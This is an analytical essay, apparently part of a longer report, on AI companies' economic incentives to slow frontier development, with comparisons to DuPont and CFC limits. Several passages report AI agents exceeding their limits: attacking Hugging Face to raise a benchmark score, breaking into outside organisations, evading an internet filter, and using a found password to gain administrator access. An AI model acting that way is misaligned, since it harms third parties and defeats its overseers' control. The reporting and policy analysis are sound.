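At the start of December, neither government had publicly proposed limiting the pace of AI development, and their leaders were days away from a fourth meeting. Their armed forces were still working on a separate memorandum to prevent military accidents, which Beijing had disclosed after the September visit, and progress had been slow, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Limits on AI would require much more of both sides than that memorandum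 would.

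## Would any AI developer profit from restraint?

Since neither government has proposed limiting the pace of AI development, a slowdown depends on whether the companies find it worthwhile. DuPont could give up CFCs because it expected to sell a more profitable replacement. An AI developer that slows down has no replacement to sell, but it might still gain if customers paid more for safer models, caution prevented expensive accidents, or regulation burdened smaller rivals more than the leaders. These gains would have to outweigh the cost of delay.

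### What a six-week delay costs

The most useful figures come from Anthropic, which published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, the company's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, though it made a small operating loss.

Almost all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI, and more than 80 per cent of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue when it gave them up, whereas Anthropic would be slowing nearly its whole business.

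Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less cautious rivals. It had already delayed a new model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by more than a month to protect the model from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would begin at least six weeks late, in January instead of November.

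To estimate the cost roughly, suppose the delay pushes all of Anthropic's later revenue back by six weeks. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate of 47 per cent a quarter, it grows by about 19 per cent in six weeks, so each later quarter brings in about 16 per cent less than it would have without the delay. For a quarter with the same revenue as the third, that is a loss of about 2.7 billion dollars.

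Growth may already be slower. An analyst at GF Securities expected Anthropic's annualised revenue to rise 10 per cent, from 81 billion dollars at the end of October to 89.1 billion by December, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. If that rise takes two months, the same delay costs about 1.1 billion dollars a quarter.

Both estimates are too high if Anthropic's existing models keep attracting new customers in the meantime, and too low if customers leave for a rival and stay there. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In the year from October 2026, Anthropic must also pay about 70 billion dollars, or 8 billion every six weeks, for computing power it has already ordered,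 although it can use that computing power to serve customers or do safety research while it waits.

Anthropic can afford such a delay. At the end of June it had about 132 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's newsletter analysis of the prospectus. Rivals are a greater obstacle than investors, who would struggle to overrule the founders because a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters.

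Delaying new models would cost each leading developer much less if they all waited together. Customers would have no newer model to switch to, and each company could keep selling its current models while putting off the expense of training new ones. But makers of open-weight models would catch up. The Chinese company Moonshot already sells one of its models at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A joint delay by the American leaders would reduce what they could charge unless those followers slowed down too.

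Restraint on recursive self-improvement probably costs a developer the most. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to build better ones, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. In November the company promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The difference may roughly indicate how much more restraint a company will accept when its rivals have to do the same.

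### Did investors reward the delay?

If investors thought that safety was profitable, news of a delay might raise a company's share price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but the price was moving sharply for other reasons.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | First day of trading | Sold at 83 dollars, closed at 97.17 |
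| Week of 23 November | Shares fell after the listing | Below 83 dollars at one point |
| 27 November | Last session before the announcement | Up 11% to 91.88 dollars |
| 30 November | Delay announced; MSCI index inclusion at the close | Up 15.9% to 106.45 dollars |
| 3 December | Investors hoped for entry to the Nasdaq-100 index | Up to 123.20 dollars during the day |

MSCI compiles stock indexes that many funds copy. When it adds a company to an index, those funds must buy the shares, whatever their managers think of the company's plans. MSCI had announced Anthropic's inclusion about ten days earlier (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*), so other investors had time to buy first. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*, cites an estimate that purchases linked to all the main indexes could exceed 19 billion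 dollars in the first month.

EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares were already up more than 3 per cent before the market opened on 30 November. *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, gives other explanations for the rally, including favourable ratings from several brokers and bargain-hunting after the earlier fall. It also suggests that Amodei's safety plan reassured some investors. MarketBeat listed the delay as bad news for the shares.

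The delay was also too small to show up in the share price, unless investors thought it would change which company led the industry. Anthropic was worth about 1.5 trillion dollars at 83 dollars a share, so the day's rise added roughly 260 billion. The higher estimate of the delay's cost, 2.7 billion dollars a quarter, is less than 0.2 per cent of the company's value, and the share price had moved by 11 per cent the day before.

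Investors may also have already known part of the news. The blog Tech Trenches, which is highly critical of Anthropic, treats the November delay as the one disclosed five weeks earlier in the October prospectus. The blog acknowledges the effect of MSCI but still concludes that the market did not see the six-week delay as a cost. That conclusion is too strong, because the shares might have risen further without the delay. A fair test would need several delays by listed companies, announced on days with no other important news.

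### Will customers pay for safety?

Amodei has argued that safety helps sell models because businesses want ones they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Some spending figures fit this. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money. Many customers therefore pay far more for Anthropic's models than cheap alternatives would cost.

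However, customers may be paying for better code rather than for safety, and the sales figures don't separate the two. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, thezvi mainly blamed the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September, after OpenAI made a much larger cut in July, so customers' willingness to pay extra has limits.

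Customers also care about some kinds of safety more than others. A business gains directly from a model that does not delete its files or leak its data. It gains much less from better protection against theft of the model, one purpose of Anthropic's delay, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Carmakers had a similar problem in the 1960s, when customers would not pay much more for cleaner exhaust.

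Some customers want fewer precautions. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove guardrails from its AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

Recruitment may be a better reason for a company to look responsible. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. This is plausible in an industry where a few researchers can make a large difference, though the evidence is Amodei's own account. It probably works best for practices that rivals can easily copy, such as publishing a safety test. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which it would not have had to do if safety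 were always profitable.

### Accidents and lawsuits

Caution would be profitable if it prevented large enough losses. Accidents are already causing delays. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four models had reached real computer systems during tests because an error left the testing environment connected to the internet. It then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. OpenAI also paused some training after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company that takes precautions early may avoid having to pause at a worse time.

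Anthropic has also told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But a delay reduces the risk only somewhat. If it costs 2.7 billion dollars, it must cut the chance of a 27-billion-dollar loss by ten percentage points to pay for itself. Even at the lower estimate of 1.1 billion dollars, a delay would not pay for itself by preventing an accident that would cost the company 1 billion, even if the company were certain it would work.

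Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because no company can pay out more than it is worth. Anthropic's prospectus mentions an existential risk to humanity, and if that happened, no one would survive to bring a claim. Accidents can also damage trust in every AI company, so a developer that prevents one bears the whole cost of its precautions but shares the benefit with its rivals. Avoiding losses is therefore a good reason for a developer to adopt security measures that protect itself, but a much weaker reason to slow down to protect everybody.

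### Would regulation favour the leaders?

In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, again accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, or shaping regulation for its own benefit. He believes the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow. He also said a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, and that developers would wait for approval of their models while China went ahead.

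Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn (2026) adds in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that food safety rules probably favour restaurant chains a little, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

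Exemptions are only a partial answer to the charge. If compliance costs 100 million dollars a year, it takes about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue of 35 billion dollars over the year to September, but 10 per cent of the revenue of a rival with 1 billion. An exemption can protect small firms far from the frontier, but a company trying to catch up would lose it just as it became a serious competitor. Tech Trenches makes this objection to Amodei's November proposal for mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods. A wait before using new models for AI research, however, would hold back the leaders most, because their models help most with research.

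Anthropic's private lobbying raises a different worry, that the company wanted few authorities to have power over it. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that leaked in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 1 billion dollars in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise the part about state rules, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law. Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting strict rules, but a company could also benefit from having few regulators.

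Writers on the ozone treaty have described environmentalists and DuPont as a coalition of "the green and the greedy". The economist Bruce Yandle described the general pattern in 1983, using the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed competition. A coalition like this can produce a good rule, as it did for ozone, so a regulation that might profit Anthropic is not necessarily bad. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, thinks both that Amodei is sincere and that regulation would suit a large incumbent like Anthropic.

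The comparison with DuPont is weaker for a slowdown than for other rules. Limits on CFCs promised DuPont a market for its more expensive substitutes. A waiting period creates no new product, so the leading AI developers would profit only if it held back their rivals more than themselves. Restrictions on open-weight models would benefit them much more, because those models push prices down. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. The details of such rules would test the charge of regulatory capture better than his support for a slowdown does.

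### Is there a threat like the one DuPont faced?

In 1986 DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because it expected strict American regulation anyway. AI companies face more laws than they did two years ago, but the regulatory threat to them differs from the one DuPont faced.

| | DuPont, 1986 | American AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in prospect | Limits on how much it could make | Mostly safety plans, testing and incident reports |
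| Federal government | EPA pressing for action | White House opposed to slowing down |
| Foreign rivals | A national law would spare them | A national law would largely spare them |
| Public mood | Alarm over the ozone hole | Distrust of AI and opposition to data centres |
| Gain from regulation | A market for substitutes | Uncertain |

California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. New York has passed a similar law. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of its rules on general-purpose models, or about 1 billion dollars for Anthropic. These laws give companies a reason to document and manage risks, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop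 AI.

The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies is a less predictable threat. The agency usually relies on the law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which it could use to penalize a company for breaking a public safety promise. That might lead companies to keep their promises or to promise less.

The White House has shown that it can act quickly against a developer. In June it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the Pentagon penalised the same company for keeping its guardrails. Neither action rewarded a developer for being cautious about pace, and Trump has said he does not want to stifle development. But DuPont also had a sympathetic White House in the early 1980s, and within a few years the ozone hole helped persuade the same administration to support international limits. An AI accident that people could picture as easily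 might have a similar effect.

Public distrust could hurt AI companies even without a new federal law. The investor Gavin Baker, who criticised Amodei alongside Sacks, blames negative views of AI for opposition across the United States to data centres, which developers need in order to expand. But it is not clear that slowing down would win people over. Amodei calls the problem a "crisis of trust" and thinks companies must solve it by delivering benefits such as cures for cancer, which could equally be an argument for going faster.

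DuPont also feared national regulation that would spare its European competitors, but it could support a treaty instead because governments were already negotiating one that would bind those competitors. American AI developers have the same reason to worry about a national law that spares their rivals in China, but they have no treaty on the pace of AI to support.

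## What have AI developers held back so far, and did rivals follow?

AI developers have no treaty to support, but several have promised restraint and a few have held back. The promises go back to 2018. Most of the stopping happened in 2026, often after a company's models had done something the company had not authorised.

### Early promises, and how they weakened

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, much as DuPont decided whether the evidence against CFCs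 met the terms of its pledge.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

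The companies preferred to promise that they would stop if their own tests found a danger. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it not to release a model it judged too risky until it had enough safeguards in place. Other leading companies followed with their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposed that a developer whose model failed such tests should pause and notify the others, who would then pause related work until everyone had suitable precautions. Developers adopted the tests but not the rule that all should pause when one does.

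The policy delayed at least one release. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei gave them almost a week for more tests, and they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), he found the delay "painful" because rivals were also about to release models.

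Anthropic then loosened its promises as its models became more capable. Its 2023 policy committed the company to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus with third-level protections, but without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 version was out of date and that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

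The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is commercially understandable, since pausing hurts a company most when a rival is close behind. But companies are also most tempted to skip precautions in a close race, so the pledge would have mattered most in the situation Anthropic removed from it.

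OpenAI's position was no firmer. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company might at times have to solve safety problems with governments and other laboratories before moving forward. He also explicitly reserved the right to change course, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic's longest delay was for Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for the public and held back from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic announced the model in April, and an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day.

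The US government imposed other delays that summer. To comply with export controls, Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 for several weeks. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to postpone the model's full rollout and offer it in restricted tiers (Fortune, 2026). This is the clearest case of restraint spreading quickly from one developer to a close rival, and it happened because the government placed similar restrictions on both.

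In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had asked them to attack the company. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026). Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause some training, Axios reported.

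OpenAI gave details in August and September. For two weeks it had stopped the reinforcement learning (reward-based training after pretraining) that prepares its latest models for release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

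After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic then paused training some unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that it was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause.

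OpenAI held back again in September, when it paused the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. An agent in a training run had evaded a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September news broke that it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

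The table lists the main voluntary cases. "No" means that no rival publicly announced a similar step in response.

| Developer | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | Did a rival match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost a week, February 2025 | Tests for bioweapons risk | No |
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June 2026 | Too dangerous for the public | Partly: OpenAI and Google later restricted access to some models |
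| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August | Hugging Face attack | Partly: Anthropic paused after its own incidents |
| Anthropic | Riskier training and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, by late August | Claude's break-ins | OpenAI had already paused |
| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Unknown, by mid-September | Safety and security | No |
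| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | From September, with no end date at the time | Agents evading controls | No |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | No |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security and alignment | No |
| Anthropic | General release of some new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Risk of misuse | No |
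| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | Keeping humans in control | No |

### What rivals did meanwhile

Nobody in this list stopped because a competitor had. Anthropic's August pause comes closest, but its own break-ins explain it well enough.

Rivals also kept releasing models. In August, Meta published an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, August 2026). Two days later SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.6 (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6, claiming GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5-level intelligence*, August 2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last ranks first on one index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, one of Google's managers had said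 the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

The companies that paused released models too. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it lifted its August hold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But new releases are weak evidence that a company has not slowed down, because it may have trained those models months earlier. A training pause in the autumn would probably not affect releases until the following year.

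Rivals did copy one kind of restraint, limiting who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity tools to a small group, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), and Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon. A company that limits access can still sell the model to its most trusted customers and use it in its own research, so it gives up much less than it would by stopping training.

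### From the employees' letter to the White House

Employees took the first joint step in July with the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for tools that would make a later slowdown possible but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune calls the wording careful and slightly vague. Some signatories were much blunter individually. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

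Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He changed his mind about speed because of AI's growing part in its own development and the Hugging Face attack. His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

1. Each company admits embedded evaluators, much as some banks admit supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
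3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

Altman agreed within days that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). He added that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies should begin without waiting for new laws. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing". OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

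Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and offered Meta's delay of a Muse model as an example of what a company could do by itself. The chiefs mostly agreed about the problem, but the only promise any of them explicitly matched was to admit evaluators. None of them offered to slow down in exchange for others doing the same.

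On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

The Accord includes all five American developers at or near the frontier, but no Chinese developer signed it. It is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it sets no limit on pace. Rivals can evidently agree within weeks when the White House invites them and the commitments demand little of them.

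Anthropic seemed reluctant to go further alone. In October, thezvi interpreted its prospectus to mean that, except for the embedded evaluators, pacing had to happen across the whole industry or not at all. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced steps it would take without its rivals.

### The two statements of 30 November

In the second part of his essay, Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule for pacing the frontier.

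Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it. Regulators could block a model at any of these stages, and could stop models that crossed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Internal use may matter as much as sales, because developers now use new models, before releasing them, to build the next ones.

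The speed limit is the most original element. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Without the wait, each new model would help to produce the next one sooner, and the cycles would keep getting shorter. The wait would set a minimum time for each cycle, however good the models become.

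Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with safety and security work exempt. Smaller experiments continue during its pretraining delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and setting up restricted computing clusters that should make its models harder to steal. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the delays "costly" and said he would extend the pretraining delay if he was not satisfied by January. The table counts the pretraining delay and the delay in Anthropic's October prospectus as one, because the dates suggest that they are the same.

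Altman and Brockman published their statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, later the same day. They argue that a system far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it shared human values. They propose limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and society could raise these limits as safety techniques improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

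OpenAI wants to base these thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity because it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next.

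Perplexity is convenient because calculating it takes little compute, and OpenAI has promised to publish its own progress even though the figures would interest competitors. But Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who set out the idea on 22 November, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore let a company make a model much more capable by other means, though Altman and Brockman propose using other evaluations alongside it.

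They want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Researchers currently read the reasoning that models write out as they work, but Brockman thinks this may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

Both plans would make further progress conditional on better safeguards, and Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common yardstick. They differ mainly over who decides. Amodei wants a law and a regulator that can block models. Altman and Brockman want the developers to agree on standards, but do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

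Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. A company in that position has little reason to pause for longer next time unless outsiders can confirm that its rivals are pausing too.

### Was the Hugging Face attack AI's ozone hole?

The ozone hole made the danger easy to picture and made limits on CFCs politically possible before scientists had settled its cause. The Montreal Protocol came about two years after scientists reported the hole. The Hugging Face attack had some of the same effect on AI companies. OpenAI paused training within weeks, Amodei cited the attack when he called for a slower pace, and the White House Accord followed less than three months later. Amodei also argued that every frontier developer should behave as if the attack had happened to it.

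Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported models that did unexpected or forbidden things during tests, including breaking into other organisations' computers, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. That makes it harder to dismiss the attack as one company's carelessness.

None of these incidents has done significant damage so far, but Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His reasoning resembles DuPont's in 1986, when the company accepted a ceiling on CFCs because of a forecast. DuPont gave up CFCs only after the Ozone Trends Panel had measured ozone loss.

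The developers also disagree about what the incidents mean. Anthropic blamed a testing partner's mistake and said it found no evidence that its models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight. In one case, an early version of a model found a stored password, gained administrator access to an outside system and changed its settings while working on an impossible task, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Meta also blamed a "misconfiguration". If the main problem is a badly sealed test environment, sealing it is a known fix that need not slow anyone down. But that is not enough if capable models pursue their goals through any opening they find.

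In the CFC case, independent scientists could measure both the ozone and the chlorine, but most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the companies. Google disclosed its models' break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them. Outsiders also struggle to trace attacks. The research laboratory Transluce found attempts by AI agents to break into a Canadian government website that resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but could not confidently attribute them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack, but the AI industry as a whole has no equivalent of the Ozone Trends Panel.

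The attack therefore resembles the 1985 ozone hole more than the 1988 findings. It gave the companies a shared example and embarrassed them into action, but it has not persuaded the White House to limit the pace of AI, and not every developer agrees that the pace is the problem.

### Is this coordination, or a gesture?

The companies have arguably begun to coordinate. Two of the industry's closest rivals published compatible proposals on the same day, all five leading American developers signed the Accord, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks of training even though a leader's advantage often lasts only a couple of months. No comparable steps followed the 2023 letter.

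Critics reply that the slowdown on offer is trivial. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to about 85, when the only safe choice is to stop. He calculates that if Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control, and nothing useful happens during each 14-day wait, the waits would delay that point by 84 days in total.

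On the same assumptions, the wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, which is within the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September. So Häggström's criticism is much stronger against what Anthropic does alone than against what it proposes for everybody. Both totals are too high, because the company's researchers would surely keep making progress with older models during the wait.

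The delays also look small next to METR's findings at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if all progress stopped for the six-week delay and for four 14-day waits, the remaining 38 weeks of the year would produce as much progress as 76 weeks at the old pace. METR's range is wide, however. At its lowest estimate, 1.3 times the old pace, the same delays would leave about 49 weeks of progress, roughly as much as a full year at the old pace.

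Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and pushes others to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that racing to stay in front also pushes rivals to race, and that the safety standard Anthropic is setting is "still woefully inadequate". He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. The record so far partly supports him. Rivals copied Anthropic's embedded evaluators and restricted releases, but none has announced it will copy the delay in pretraining.

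Other critics think Amodei goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that the plan depends entirely on trustworthy regulators and that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would control AI. Tech Trenches is suspicious because Anthropic alone sets the dates of its pauses and decides when they have achieved their purpose.

Häggström goes further than asking for longer delays. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), the position that a company that might destroy the world should stop even if its rivals don't. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and the software developer Vitalik Buterin have criticised Alexander's argument.

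A company that stopped alone would gain only about as much time as its lead over rivals, perhaps two months. Anthropic's 14-day waits, repeated over six generations, would add up to more than that. The case for stopping alone therefore depends on whether the shock would persuade competitors and governments to act. The pauses of 2026 give little reason to expect this, since no rival is known to have stopped in response to one. But those pauses were short, and the companies presented them as ordinary caution or repairs after an accident. No leading developer has shut down its frontier work and declared it too dangerous to continue, which would be a very different signal.

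## Could outsiders tell whether an AI developer had slowed down?

Outsiders would struggle to confirm that an AI developer had paused, because training a model leaves few traces outside the company. Biologists and CFC makers were easier to check. A biologist who ran a deferred experiment in 1974 gained little from it until the results were published, and most laboratories relied on public funders. CFC producers reported their output to governments, and anyone could sample the air the gas went into. These checks were imperfect, because a paper can misdescribe an experiment, and scientists took about six years to notice and report the illegal CFC-11, though they did so without access to any factory.

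Training happens inside a data centre and produces a file of numbers. Outsiders learn about a model if the company releases it, perhaps months after training ended, but the company may use it only internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. The dates became public through METR, a non-profit evaluator that had examined Anthropic's records. One model finished in August or September, around the time Anthropic paused some of its riskier training. This is consistent with the pause, which covered only part of the company's work, but the public could not have known how much had continued.

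Even specialists misjudged the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. He adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

### What can anyone check about the November delay?

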